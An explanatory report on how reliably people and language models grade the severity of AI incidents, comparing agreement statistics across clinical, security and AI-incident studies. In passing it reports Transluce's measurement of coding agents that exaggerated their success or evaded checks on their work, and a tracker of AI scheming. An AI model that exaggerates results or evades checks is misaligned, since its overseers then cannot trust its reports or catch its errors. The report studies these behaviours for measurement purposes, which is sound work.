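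Two raters can agree on nearly every record and still have a low kappa when a label is rare. For *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two annotators labelled how organisations had responded to AI incidents in 300 records. For one rare label, protections against conflicts of interest, they agreed 97% of the time, but kappa was 0.17. They both used the label on only one record, and just one of them used it on nine others.

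Ranking two comparisons by raw agreement can put them in the wrong order. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, family doctors agreed with each other on whether avoidable harm had occurred in 92.9% of 3,447 cases, with a kappa of 0.12. They agreed with the research team in only 69.0% of 335 cases, but with a higher kappa of 0.37.

Small samples also make kappa imprecise. The 100 incidents in the example include only 15 that anyone called severe, so the 95% interval for kappa runs from about 0.16 to 0.73. If an interval includes zero, the raters may have agreed no more than they would by chance. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared an expert ranking of security risks with a ranking based on incidents and got a weighted kappa of 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57.

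A database that publishes the whole table of paired ratings lets readers calculate any of these measures. It could also supplement the random test sample with cases that look severe, provided it reports the two groups separately.

### Scales with more than two levels

On a five-level scale, a 2 against a 3 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5, but ordinary kappa counts them the same. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a cost that grows with the gap, and compares the average cost with what chance would produce:

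weighted kappa = 1 − (observed cost / cost expected by chance)

Suppose two pairs of raters each grade 100 incidents on a three-level scale. Every rater assigns level 1 to 40 incidents, level 2 to 20 and level 3 to 40, and each pair disagrees on 20 incidents. When they disagree, the first pair's ratings always differ by one level and the second pair's by two.

| Measure | Gaps of one level | Gaps of two levels |
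|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 80% | 80% |
| Kappa | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Weighted kappa, cost = gap | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Weighted kappa, cost = gap squared | 0.88 | 0.50 |

With the first set of weights, random ratings would be 0.96 levels apart on average. The first pair's ratings are 0.2 levels apart on average, so its weighted kappa is 1 − 0.2 / 0.96, or 0.79. Weighted kappa depends on the choice of weights, so anyone who publishes one should name the weights. Both sets also treat every step on the scale as the same size, which is convenient but often wrong for an ordinal scale.

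Krippendorff's alpha also compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, but it works with any number of raters, even if some of them skipped cases. It has an ordinal version for ranked levels. For the 100 incidents in the first example, alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa.

Most readers will find percentages of agreement easier to use than alpha, so it helps to publish both. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), 16 volunteers scored how AI models' social impacts had been evaluated, and alpha was 0.75 for one set of reports and 0.83 for another. Across both sets, 85.4% of 390 paired scores matched exactly and 96.2% were within one point.

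### "Fair", "moderate" and "substantial"

Researchers often translate these scores into words, but the bands are conventions and they differ. Under the usual ones, which Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2020), in *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, set out, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, called a kappa "substantial" only above 0.75. A score of 0.70 is therefore substantial in one paper and moderate in the other. (Two studies that also tested language models put human agreement at 0.31 and 0.70.)

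The bands also don't account for how common each severity level is. The two raters who matched 90% of the time had "moderate" agreement when severe incidents were rare, and agreement at the top of "substantial" when they were common. Whether agreement is good enough also depends on how the ratings are used, so a band alone can't establish it. A team choosing what to read first can tolerate more disagreement than a team running a tracker that publishes a count of severe incidents.

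### Two studies of AI incidents

The larger study, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), is about harm to children. The researchers collected 1,331 incidents, mostly from the OECD's monitor, and coded the type of harm and the main failure behind each one. They did not grade severity, but when they couldn't confirm from the reports whether harm had fully occurred, they added a yes-or-no flag for a plausible worst case, which is similar to a judgment of potential harm.

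Jiao and colleagues had two coders work independently and measured their agreement on a random sample of 150 incidents before any discussion. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failure modes, and kappa was 0.58 for the worst-case flags. By Krippendorff's convention, firm conclusions need an alpha above 0.80, and values from 0.67 to 0.80 support only tentative ones. The researchers therefore treat their findings on failure modes as provisional and the flags as indicative.

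The coders disagreed most where categories overlap, such as improper use and malicious use. The lower score for the flags is weak evidence that people find possible harm harder to judge than actual harm. Kappa and alpha are different measures, and if the flags were rare, that alone would lower kappa.

In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested a form for describing AI security incidents. Three of the researchers filled it in for five incidents. Because coders could write their own tags, the team measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tags two coders share by the number of different tags they used between them. If one coder writes "privacy" and "fraud" and another writes "privacy" and "outage", the index is one third. The scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.78, with a mean of 0.71.

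The coders disagreed most over how to classify harm. Two of the three had much less background in that subject than the third, and Bieringer and colleagues conclude that coders need guidelines. That is plausible, but with five incidents and no second group of coders, the test can't show whether the disagreement came from a lack of guidelines or a lack of experience. The coders also disagreed on whether an incident could affect other AI systems, another question about what might happen.

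### Security professionals who disagree with themselves

CVSS, the scoring system for software flaws, has detailed definitions, worked examples and an online calculator. Wunder and colleagues studied how far its users agree by asking 196 of them to score flaws under version 3.1. Each person got four flaws from a set of eight, and the researchers focused on three metrics that experienced users had called difficult.

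Participants split about 60 to 40 on Scope, which records whether damage can cross a security boundary, for all five flaws where the researchers examined it. One participant compared asking ten people about it to "10 coin tosses". Participants also disagreed about a flaw that lets an attacker plant code in a web page, where it runs whenever someone visits. The official examples count the visit as user interaction, but only 58% of participants did. In the worked CVSS example, the user interaction metric alone could move a flaw from critical to high.

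Some participants also worked backwards from the score they wanted. One wrote of "arbitrarily selecting" a physical attack vector to force a low score. Detailed metrics can't prevent this, but publishing the value chosen for each metric makes it visible.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of their original flaws, mixed in with two that were new to them. Wunder and colleagues report that 68% changed a severity rating, which seems to mean at least one of their two. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43%) fell in a different severity band from the original rating.

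The descriptions of the flaws hadn't changed, so new evidence can't explain why people changed their ratings. They probably change their ratings of ordinary flaws less often, because the researchers picked two of the four repeated flaws for the disagreement they had caused, and the other two were weaknesses that some participants didn't consider vulnerabilities. Still, people who can't reproduce their own ratings won't reliably match anyone else's.

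### Clinicians grading harm to patients

Hospitals have graded harm for much longer than AI databases have. *Reliability of a rating scale to measure severity of adverse healthcare events* (Anatchkova, Harik and colleagues, 2013) tested a five-level US government scale: no harm, mild harm, moderate harm, severe harm and death. Nine physicians, nurses and pharmacists with varying experience took the same training and then rated the same 400 cases, which covered eight types of event, such as falls and medication errors.

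The study reported a kappa of 0.51 for the clinicians, using a version of kappa that assumes raters choosing at random would pick every level equally often. On a five-level scale, that corresponds to two clinicians matching about 61% of the time. The same version would give the 100 AI incidents a score of 0.80 instead of 0.44, so the clinicians' 0.51 isn't comparable with the 0.58 for worst-case flags.

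The clinicians agreed most about death and least about mild harm. Raters of AI incidents should likewise find it easier to apply an anchor based on deaths than to tell a minor injury from a moderate one.

Most of the variation in the cases' average ratings came from real differences between the cases, even though kappa was moderate. This is possible because kappa depends on whether two individuals choose the same level, while an average of several ratings can put cases in roughly the right order even if individuals are often one level apart. Walsh, Harik and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Harm in Health Care*, estimated that a single rater would put about 5% of reviews of severe harm in the wrong category, and that a second rater greatly improved reliability.

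Some published agreement scores leave out the hardest cases. In *Getting the whole story*, two researchers graded harm in patients' complaints and reached a weighted kappa of 0.63 after excluding reports with too little information about harm. An AI incident database that did the same would test its raters on the cases where they have the least reason to disagree.

### Random disagreement and harsh raters

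Two raters can disagree because each is a little erratic or because one is consistently harsher, and kappa can't distinguish between these causes. In the example of 100 incidents, each rater chose the higher grade in five of the ten disagreements. If A had instead chosen "severe" in all ten, A would have rated 15 incidents severe and B only five. Agreement would still be 90%, and kappa would rise slightly, to 0.46.

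The direction of two raters' disagreements shows whether one is stricter than the other. If they are equally strict, about half the disagreements should go each way, and ten disagreements would all go the same way by chance about once in 500 times. On a scale with more than two levels, a stricter rater's levels will be higher on average across the cases both raters rated.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* has a less extreme example. The annotators disagreed on whether the access management label applied to 23 records. One annotator applied it to 18 of these, and the other applied it to the remaining five. If both were equally inclined to use the label, a split that uneven would have about a 1% chance of occurring. One such result among 32 labels could be luck, but the same annotator also applied several other labels more often, including data governance (13 records against eight). Kappa for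 access management was a respectable 0.70, so someone who looked only at kappa would have missed the pattern.

With more raters, the spread can be very wide. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012) gave 30 trained physicians the same 319 reports of patients who had bad outcomes after leaving hospital. The physicians judged whether medical care had caused each outcome. The most lenient blamed care in 7% of cases and the harshest in 68%. The physicians did not unanimously blame care in any case, and the median kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.26.

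A hospital that relied on one of these physicians could have reported almost any rate of medical harm, depending on which one it chose. Physicians' years since graduation, experience of reviewing cases and involvement in lawsuits made no significant difference to how strict they were. A database therefore has to measure how strict its raters are, because it can't predict this from their backgrounds.

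These physicians were judging cause, which may be more open to opinion than severity. In the study by Anatchkova and colleagues, differences in strictness accounted for only a small part of the variation. The comparison also requires that raters see the same cases or randomly assigned ones. If one person rates all the car crashes and another all the chatbot complaints, the first will give higher grades for physical harm without being stricter.

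When people rate the same case twice, some months apart, their ratings show random error. In the CVSS study, 27 of the changed ratings went up and 24 went down, so participants had become less consistent rather than stricter. In *An evaluation of the Global trigger Tool method*, hospital teams reviewed their own old cases again. They agreed with their earlier judgement on whether there had been any harm 84.9% of the time, but were less consistent about its severity.

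Random error and bias need different remedies. Adding raters to each case averages out random error. A harsh rater needs feedback on cases with known grades, or a statistical correction, because having that person rate more incidents only spreads the bias. Voting helps with both problems, up to a point. In Forster and colleagues' model, when two of three physicians judged that care was to blame, they had at least a 75% chance of being right, and the chance reached 95% only when all three agreed.

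### Whether anchors, training and tie-break rules help

The evidence that better anchors improve agreement is mostly indirect, such as the clinicians' better agreement on death than on mild harm. *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* reports a more direct comparison, based on surveys of hospital safety managers about an older and a newer version of the same US harm scale. Overall agreement was slightly lower with the new version (kappa 0.47) than with the old one (0.51), though it rose for some scenarios and fell for others. The two surveys went to different groups of managers, so this wasn't a clean test, but it shows that a revised scale needs testing before anyone assumes it is better.

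General patient safety training does not ensure agreement either. Almost all of the 287 Korean nurses in Lee and colleagues' study had received it, but their kappa for harm in nine scenarios was only 0.21. For a mislabelled specimen, 110 nurses chose moderate harm, 66 severe harm and 103 the top level, which the scale reserved for errors that may have contributed to a death. Lee and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a lack of specific training in grading harm. They may be right, but they had no group with such training for comparison.

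Consulting the instructions while rating may matter more than having once studied them. In the CVSS study, people who consulted the official documents while scoring gave more correct answers. Years of experience and attending the official course made no difference, although very few participants had taken the course. About 30% had never read the documents. The documents may not account for all of the difference, because more careful people may be more likely to look things up.

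*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports the best agreement for AI incidents. Two raters first tested the rulebook by labelling about a fifth of 156 service failures. They discussed their disagreements and rewrote it. Five engineers then labelled the incidents, and a check of 31 labels gave a kappa of 0.89. But the labels were technical causes, which are probably easier to agree on than severity, and nobody tried the task without the rulebook.

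Agreement can rise sharply when reviewers rate cases a second time. In *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization*, kappas between pairs of reviewers rose from 0.14–0.33 to 0.62–0.76 after they re-rated cases. However, agreement on cases they have already reviewed doesn't establish that they would agree on new ones, so a database should test its raters on incidents they haven't seen.

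None of these studies tested a tie-break rule on its own. Such a rule should help when both raters think levels 2 and 3 fit, because both will then choose the same level. It could increase disagreement when only one rater is unsure. If A is sure of level 2 and B is torn between 2 and 3, a rule to "take the higher level" makes B choose 3, when B might otherwise have chosen 2 and agreed with A.

A trial of the rule would be fairly cheap. Database staff could randomly assign raters to instructions with or without the rule, give everyone the same unseen incidents, and compare how often raters in each group agree and how many incidents each group calls severe. The second comparison is necessary because a rule can lead raters to agree on a grade that is too high.

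## How well automated raters match people

The MIT AI Incident Tracker and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience both rely on LLM raters. Because both models and people make mistakes, the usual test is whether a model disagrees with people more than people disagree with each other.

Three tests comparing automated raters with people appeared in 2026. In each, at least one model did as well as the human raters or better, by the researchers' own measure. But the tests are weaker evidence of human-level rating than those results suggest, and only MIT's concerned the severity of harm.

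### MIT's test on ten incidents

For its pilot study, the MIT AI Risk Initiative picked ten incidents, one from each of the seven risk domains in its taxonomy and one more from each of the three most common. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the original reports and followed the same instructions as the models. Each reviewer gave 100 severity ratings, rating every incident on ten types of harm. They also sorted the incidents under four other schemes, including the risk tiers of the EU's AI Act. They then agreed on consensus labels.

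The two reviewers' independent severity ratings had a weighted kappa of only 0.31. Several of the eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6, scored higher than that against the consensus labels. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 scored highest. Haiku and Gemma are small models, so rating severity may not require a powerful one, but with only ten incidents their lead could also be luck.

Each model also rated the incidents three times to test its consistency. Averaged over the five schemes, self-consistency ranged from 69% for Haiku 4.5, which was among the best models on severity, to 94% for Opus 4.6. If a tracker ran Haiku only once per incident, some published ratings would depend on chance.

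The models did much worse on the EU risk tiers, where the reviewers had agreed more closely (0.56). Four of the eight models did worse than chance. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 to read the models' explanations and suggest clearer instructions, and it proposed five clarifications. With all five in the prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human agreement figure on all five schemes.

The researchers tested the new instructions on the ten incidents that had inspired them, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other incidents. They also tried six versions of the prompt, which made a high score by chance more likely. If six prompts were each right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, there would be about a 62% chance that at least one got nine or ten of the ten incidents right. The initiative plans to set aside human-reviewed incidents for future checks. The severity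 result isn't affected, because the researchers didn't revise the severity instructions.

The pilot also covered only the tracker's ten original types of harm. It therefore provides no evidence about ratings for the three newer ones.

### The Centre's test on 52 posts

Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested the scoring stage of the Centre's pipeline, in which a model grades the evidence for scheming in a social media post from 0 to 9. They chose 52 posts, including examples of each behaviour they were looking for and some posts with none. Two expert reviewers scored every post using the rubric from the model's prompt. The consensus score was the average of the two scores, unless these were more than two points apart, in which case the reviewers discussed the post.

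The reviewers agreed with each other at a weighted kappa of 0.70. Nine models each scored every post three times, and the researchers averaged each model's agreement with the consensus over the three runs. Opus 4.6 had the highest agreement, at 0.77, and was the only model to exceed the reviewers' figure. Agreement was between 0.41 and 0.60 for four models and lower for one.

All nine were fairly consistent from one run to the next, with weighted kappas of 0.81 to 0.98. MIT's figures of 69% to 94% aren't comparable with these because they are percentages of identical answers.

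### A test that compared the model with individuals

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) used Claude 3.5 Haiku to decide whether incidents fit a precise question, such as how many autonomous vehicle crashes caused injury or damage. The model checked separately whether each incident involved the right subject (an autonomous vehicle) and the right event (injury or damage). An incident counted as a full match only if it met both conditions.

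Three people checked a sample for the vehicle question, and four did so for a question about AI chatbots. The researchers calculated kappa for every pair of raters, counting the model as a rater. For both questions, the model's average agreement with a person on full matches was higher than the average between two people.

| Test | What raters judged | Agreement between people | Agreement with a model | What the model was compared with |
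|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT pilot | Severity of harm, ten incidents | 0.31 | Above 0.31 for several models | Consensus after discussion |
| Centre's test | Evidence of scheming, 52 posts | 0.70 | 0.77 for the best of nine | Usually the average of two reviewers |
| Vehicle question | Whether an incident fits | 0.56 | 0.69 | Each person separately |
| Chatbot question | Whether an incident fits | 0.68 | 0.81 | Each person separately |

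The model's results were weaker on the separate parts of each question. For vehicles, it agreed with people more than people agreed with each other about the subject (0.77 against 0.67), but much less about the event (0.51 against 0.80). For chatbots, it agreed with people slightly less than they agreed with each other on both parts.

One person agreed perfectly with the model on the chatbot question, which no other pair of raters did. Mengesha and colleagues suspect this rater may have seen the model's answers. Without that pair, the model's average agreement falls from 0.81 to about 0.75, still above the humans' 0.68. They call the test a "sanity check" because it had so few raters and used one model in a single run. The raters also recorded severity, but the paper has no agreement figures for severity.

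### Why a consensus label makes the test easier

MIT and the Centre compared each model with a consensus label, but compared the human reviewers with each other. This favours the models, because the consensus is easier to agree with than either reviewer alone. Combining two people's ratings cancels out some of each person's slips and habits.

A short calculation gives a rough idea of the advantage. Suppose three raters are equally reliable and equally strict, and their errors are unrelated. If the weighted kappa between any two of them is k, with squared gaps as the cost, then the expected weighted kappa between one rater and the average of the other two is:

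4k / (3 + k)

The Centre's reviewers had a k of 0.70, so a third reviewer who was as good as the other two would score about 0.76 against their average. Opus 4.6 scored 0.77, which suggests that it was about as good as one reviewer, but not that it was better.

For MIT's severity ratings, the same formula raises the baseline from 0.31 to about 0.37. This estimate is rougher because MIT's reviewers reached their consensus by discussion. Still, a model that scored 0.33 would beat the published baseline but fall short of the fairer one.

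Comparing each reviewer with the consensus would instead unfairly favor the reviewer, whose own rating makes up half of the consensus. Under the same assumptions, each of the Centre's reviewers would score about 0.92. The fair method is to compare the model with each person separately, as Mengesha and colleagues did. MIT and the Centre could do this with the ratings they already have.

### Small and unusual samples

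The samples are too small to show whether a model's high score reflects ability or chance. With 52 posts, a rough 95% interval around the reviewers' 0.70 runs from 0.53 to 0.82, which includes the best model's 0.77. The Centre also picked the best of nine models using the same posts it reported the score on, so some of that model's lead is probably luck.

Each reviewer in MIT's initiative gave 100 severity ratings, but these cover only ten incidents, so they are weaker evidence than 100 independent ratings would be. A reviewer who misunderstands one incident may get several of the ten ratings for that incident wrong. For the schemes with one rating per incident, the initiative treats a difference of one or two incidents as noise.

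The Centre's sample also had a far larger share of relevant posts than its pipeline normally handles. In real use, only about one post in 200 scored 5 or more. If the model wrongly passed one irrelevant post in 400, roughly half of those posts would be false reports. A test on 52 posts is too small to detect an error rate that low.

The three tests also come from overlapping teams. Simon Mylius, who built the tracker's original pipeline, co-wrote both the Centre's paper and the paper by Mengesha and colleagues. A test by people with no stake in these tools would be more convincing, though the overlap doesn't make the results wrong.

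### Why the Centre's 0.70 can't be compared with MIT's 0.31

The Centre's scale grades how strong the evidence of scheming is, while MIT's grades how bad the harm was. The Centre's reviewers may have been much better than MIT's, or its rubric clearer, but because the scales measure different things, the two kappas don't establish either.

Kappa also falls when most incidents belong at the same level. Suppose two raters grade 100 incidents on a five-level scale, match on 80 of them and differ by one level on the other 20. If each rater uses all five levels equally often, their weighted kappa (using squared differences) is 0.95. If each gives 80 incidents a 1 and the other 20 a 2, it is 0.38.

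MIT's ratings probably resemble the second case, since most incidents cause no harm in most categories. The Centre deliberately included clear examples and irrelevant posts, which would have spread out its scores and raised kappa.

A model's score is best compared with the human score on the same test, but the ratio or gap between the two scores can't be applied to another test.

### A low baseline is easy to meet

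A model can match people on a task that people do badly. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's human baseline for severity was 0.31, and several models passed it with their original instructions. The baseline for the EU risk tiers was 0.56, and the models needed new instructions to reach it. The Initiative suggests that the higher baseline is one reason for the difference.

Human raters agreed with each other much more closely in another test. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) used a model to identify which work tasks AI had affected in each incident. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 incidents and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.89. The model's agreement with them was lower, though still in the range usually called substantial.

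Bieringer and colleagues also found that ChatGPT agreed with human coders less than the coders agreed with each other. On their form for AI security incidents, the model's tags overlapped with the coders' by about 0.55, compared with 0.71 among the coders. They concluded that language models should support human annotators instead of replacing them. Newer models might well do better.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?*, the study of how organisations respond to incidents, reports a more favourable result. On its 300 test records, a model agreed with each of the two annotators, who hadn't seen its answers, more than the annotators agreed with each other. The comparison is fair and the sample is reasonably large. But it is probably easier to tell from a news story whether a company apologised or withdrew a product than how severe the harm was.

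On the tracker's timeline page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative describes the model's agreement with expert consensus as "comparable" to the agreement between two experts, and says an article will follow. On the main page, it says a systematic validation study "has not yet been completed". Both statements are accurate, because the comparison covered ten incidents and was a pilot rather than a systematic study. But a reader who saw only the timeline page could easily take "comparable" to mean "reliable", when the experts' own agreement on severity was only 0.31.

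### The 2025 spot check

Before the pilot, the main evidence about the tracker's accuracy was an informal check. In April 2025, Mylius estimated that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points from what a person would give. Differences were more common in categories that depend on the wording of reports than in those with numerical anchors. A few incidents had much wider gaps, some of which he traced to sparse or inconsistent reports.

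This figure is a poor guide to the current ratings. The tracker used a 0-to-10 scale at the time, so a two-point difference was less serious than a two-level difference on today's five-level scale. Mylius also didn't say how many incidents he checked, and he called the patterns in the data "illustrative" until further validation.

### Errors that an agreement score can hide

A model can have a respectable kappa and still distort a severity record, especially if its errors all go in the same direction. Suppose the consensus puts 100 incidents at levels 1 to 4, with 25 at each level, and a model rates every incident one level too high. Its weighted kappa (with squared gaps) would still be 0.71, slightly higher than the figure for the Centre's two reviewers, but it would put 50 incidents at level 4 or above instead of 25.

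Readers also need to know the direction of a model's errors, which a published kappa doesn't show, to tell whether an instruction to choose the lower score, like the Centre's, corrects the model's inflated scores, leaves some of the bias or overcorrects. For the EU risk tiers, MIT found that 43% of errors were too high and 57% too low, but its report has no equivalent figures for harm severity.

Models also tend to bunch their ratings in a narrow band of the scale, which the initiative calls score-range bias. Suppose a model rates every 1 as a 2 and every 5 as a 4, but gets the other levels right. Its average rating could still be right, and no rating would be off by more than one level, but it would never rate an incident as a catastrophe. Database maintainers should check for this bias by comparing how often the model and the human raters use each level.

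#### The same mistake on every similar case

Different people tend to make different mistakes, some of which cancel out, but a model that misapplies a definition may make the same mistake on thousands of incidents. High self-consistency doesn't rule out such mistakes, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

Several models voting together can still disagree with people. For *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, three models from different developers voted on the type of 6,639 incidents, and a reviewer labelled 1,200 incidents before seeing the votes. The models were right 93% of the time when they filed an incident under prompt injection (hidden or malicious instructions to an AI system), but only 13% of the time when they filed one under weaknesses in vector stores (databases that AI systems search for relevant text). They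 often confused vector store incidents with cases where someone had tampered with a model's data.

These were types of incident, not severity levels, but the same thing could happen with severity. If a model takes "casualties" to include the injured, for example, it could rate every accident with a few serious injuries as level 3 instead of level 2.

Errors this regular can at least be measured. If only 13% of the incidents a model places in a category belong there, researchers can adjust the category's total, provided they also estimate how many true cases the model missed. The OWASP researchers did this for their counts. But the adjustment doesn't identify which records are wrong, and it depends on checking records like the ones being counted. All 323 of the OWASP researchers' direct checks of precision used technical security records, rather than the news-based records of AI harm that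 are closer to what incident trackers use.

#### Lost caveats and invented details

A model can also make mistakes when it extracts the harms from the reports, before it rates them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that models occasionally invent details.

A more common problem may be that automated raters drop caveats. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Claude Opus 5.5 checked 375 statements that GPT-5-mini had extracted from 100 news articles and judged 86.7% of them faithful to the articles. Most of the rest left out the article's hedging or its attribution to a source, and the errors were concentrated in articles that weren't in English. Because a model did the checking, the percentage may be somewhat off.

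In the coding-agent case, the extraction step might turn "one analyst puts the loss as high as $2 million" into "the company lost $2 million". The rating step would then correctly follow its instructions and rate the case a 3, with no indication that the loss is uncertain.

An automated rater's reading of one or two records can occasionally determine most of a total. Mengesha and colleagues had their model estimate how many times harm occurred in each incident. For their question about chatbots and self-harm, it counted two instances in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two records that weren't single events: a statement by OpenAI about how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and an assessment of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. The model had correctly judged both records relevant, so testing only its relevance judgments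 would not have exposed the problem.

#### New instructions and new models

Small changes in the wording of a rater's instructions can alter many ratings at once. Five clarifications brought Opus 4.6 up to the human baseline on the EU risk tiers. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* went through three versions of its extraction prompt because the first counted general company policies as responses to an incident. A database should therefore publish its exact instructions and treat any change to them as a change of rater.

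Replacing the model also changes the rater, even if the instructions stay the same. In MIT's pilot, eight models with identical instructions ranged from worse than chance to much better than chance on the EU risk tiers. According to Mylius, the original tracker used the newest version of Claude Sonnet, so its rater could change whenever Anthropic released a new version.

The initiative's plan to reclassify the whole database with a new model at least avoids mixing two raters in one dataset. Before switching models, a database's developers can run both on the same human-rated incidents and compare how many incidents each assigns to each severity level. If the new model rates twice as many incidents as severe, the developers need to know that even if its kappa is slightly better.

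### Using a second, sceptical model

Severe ratings attract the most attention, so they deserve an extra check. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the AI research organisation Transluce, describes one way to do this. Transluce examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, looking for agents that exaggerated their success or evaded checks on their work. A case was "severe" if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code to a live system.

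The procedure for developing the ratings had four main steps:

1. A model drafted detailed instructions from a short description and some examples, and people revised them.
2. The researchers ran the instructions on 100 random sessions, read cases that the model had marked severe, and corrected the instructions.
3. A second model from another developer, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed each severe case. It wrote the strongest argument that the behaviour had not occurred, and then decided whether to overturn the rating.
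4. People read the cases where the models disagreed and revised the instructions again.

Claude Opus 5 was the main rater. It found severe evasion of checks in 1.9% of sessions in the public set and severe exaggeration in 1.8%. When so few cases are severe, even a low rate of false alarms could account for much of the severe ratings, so it makes sense to look for false alarms in particular.

When the Centre averaged the scores of two models, no pair did better than Opus 4.6 alone. If the second model writes an objection instead of a score, it can point out a missing fact or an unsupported step that a person can check.

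The main drawback of this review is that a sceptic given only the cases marked severe can remove false alarms but can't find severe cases that the first model missed. Suppose 100 incidents in a database are truly severe. The first model marks 80 of them severe, along with 40 others, for a total of 120. The sceptic then correctly overturns 30 of the 40 false alarms but wrongly overturns eight real cases. A larger share of the remaining cases is truly severe (72 of 82), but the total has gone from 20% too high to 18% too low.

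A database that publishes counts should therefore also give the second model a random sample of cases rated just below severe, and prompt it to argue for the higher rating. In the coding-agent case, the second model would use the available loss estimates to make the strongest argument for a 3. A person could then compare that argument with the first model's explanation for its 2.

Transluce also told its rater not to speculate: "Unknown resolves to false, not to true." This instruction favours the lower rating when evidence is missing, and Transluce acknowledges that session records often contained too little information to judge severity. For example, the researchers couldn't always tell how much a skipped test mattered without seeing the rest of the code. Transluce's raters could mark a session as a "tough call", but only when they doubted whether the behaviour had occurred. A severity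 database would need a similar mark for doubt about the severity level, so that people could review those cases first.

Human review is still necessary because two models can make the same mistake, as three models did in the OWASP study. People also have to read a random sample of the cases on which the models agree, or they will miss errors that both models make. If they change the instructions after reading those cases, they need new cases for the next test.

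## What the choice of rule does to trend statistics

Most readers see severity ratings as a trend, such as a chart of severe incidents per year. In the invented example below, the trend depends mainly on whether a tracker rates ambiguous incidents as severe or not severe.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 100 | 150 | 1.5 times |
| Clearly severe | 20 | 24 | 1.2 times |
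| Ambiguous | 10 | 45 | 4.5 times |
| Severe, rounding down | 20 (20%) | 24 (16%) | 1.2 times |
| Severe, rounding up | 30 (30%) | 69 (46%) | 2.3 times |

Two trackers can report different trends from the same records, even if each applies one rule consistently in both years. The one that rounds ambiguous cases down can report that severe incidents are a shrinking share of the total, while the one that rounds them up can report that severe incidents more than doubled and now make up nearly half of all incidents.

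### When a fixed rule is enough

A fixed rule that makes every year's count too high leaves the growth rate between years unchanged only if ambiguous cases grow at the same rate as clear ones.

When a tracker rounds up, its growth figure is a weighted average of the growth in clearly severe cases and the growth in ambiguous ones. The weights are their shares of the first year's count:

(20/30) × 1.2 + (10/30) × 4.5 = 0.8 + 1.5 = 2.3

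If ambiguous cases had also grown 1.2 times, from 10 to 12, the tracker would have counted 30 and then 36 severe incidents. Under either rule, the severe count would have grown 1.2 times and the severe share would have fallen by a fifth.

The number of ambiguous cases can easily grow faster than the number of clear ones. A new kind of incident may fit the scale's anchors badly, as psychological harm from chatbots does, or journalists may cover more incidents in less detail. Recent incidents are also more likely to be ambiguous because investigators have had less time to establish the facts. A tracker that compares last month with last year will therefore tend to show more ambiguity last month, even if the incidents themselves are no different.

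### The widest limits on growth

Year 1 had between 20 and 30 severe incidents and year 2 had between 24 and 69, depending on how many of the ambiguous cases were severe. The ratio of year 2 to year 1 is lowest if every ambiguous case was severe in year 1 and none was in year 2, which gives 24/30, or 0.8. It is highest if none was severe in year 1 and every one was in year 2, which gives 69/20, or 3.45. The records are therefore compatible with anything from a 20% fall to more than a tripling.

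The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind for problems such as surveys in which some people don't answer. An analyst first assumes that every missing answer is "no", then that every one is "yes", and reports both results. For the share of severe incidents, the calculation is:

severe share = clearly severe share + q × ambiguous share

Here q is the unknown proportion of ambiguous cases that are truly severe, which can range from 0 to 1. The gap between the two limits therefore equals the ambiguous share, which is 10 percentage points in year 1 and 30 in year 2. Resolving half of the ambiguous cases would halve the gap, but collecting more incident reports of the same quality wouldn't narrow it.

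If raters disagree about what "serious" means rather than about a fact, no further fact would settle the rating. The limits then show how much the trend depends on how raters interpret the scale.

Analysts can get narrower limits by adding an assumption, provided they state it. Suppose q, the share of ambiguous cases that are actually severe, is unknown but the same in both years. Growth is then (24 + 45q) / (20 + 10q), which runs from 1.2 when q is 0 to 2.3 when q is 1. The number of severe incidents has therefore risen whatever the value of q, but their share of the total has risen only if q is above 0.2. If raters gave each ambiguous case a 30% chance of being severe, and were right on average, the best estimates are 23 severe incidents in year 1 and 37.5 in year 2. The number then grows by a factor of 1.6, and the share rises slightly from 23% to 25%.

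The tracker's staff can test the assumption that q is constant by investigating a random sample of ambiguous cases from each year. This test matters because q may well change. If most of the new ambiguous cases are minor incidents with little detail reported, q will have fallen, and the estimate of 37.5 will be too high.

These limits don't allow for chance. If severe incidents occur independently, a rise from 20 to 24 would be weak evidence of a worsening trend even with no ambiguous cases. A 95% interval for the underlying growth factor would be about 0.7 to 2.2.

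### The Centre's 4.9-fold rise

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which searches posts on X for evidence of scheming by AI systems, found 698 incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. It counted 65 in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold rise.

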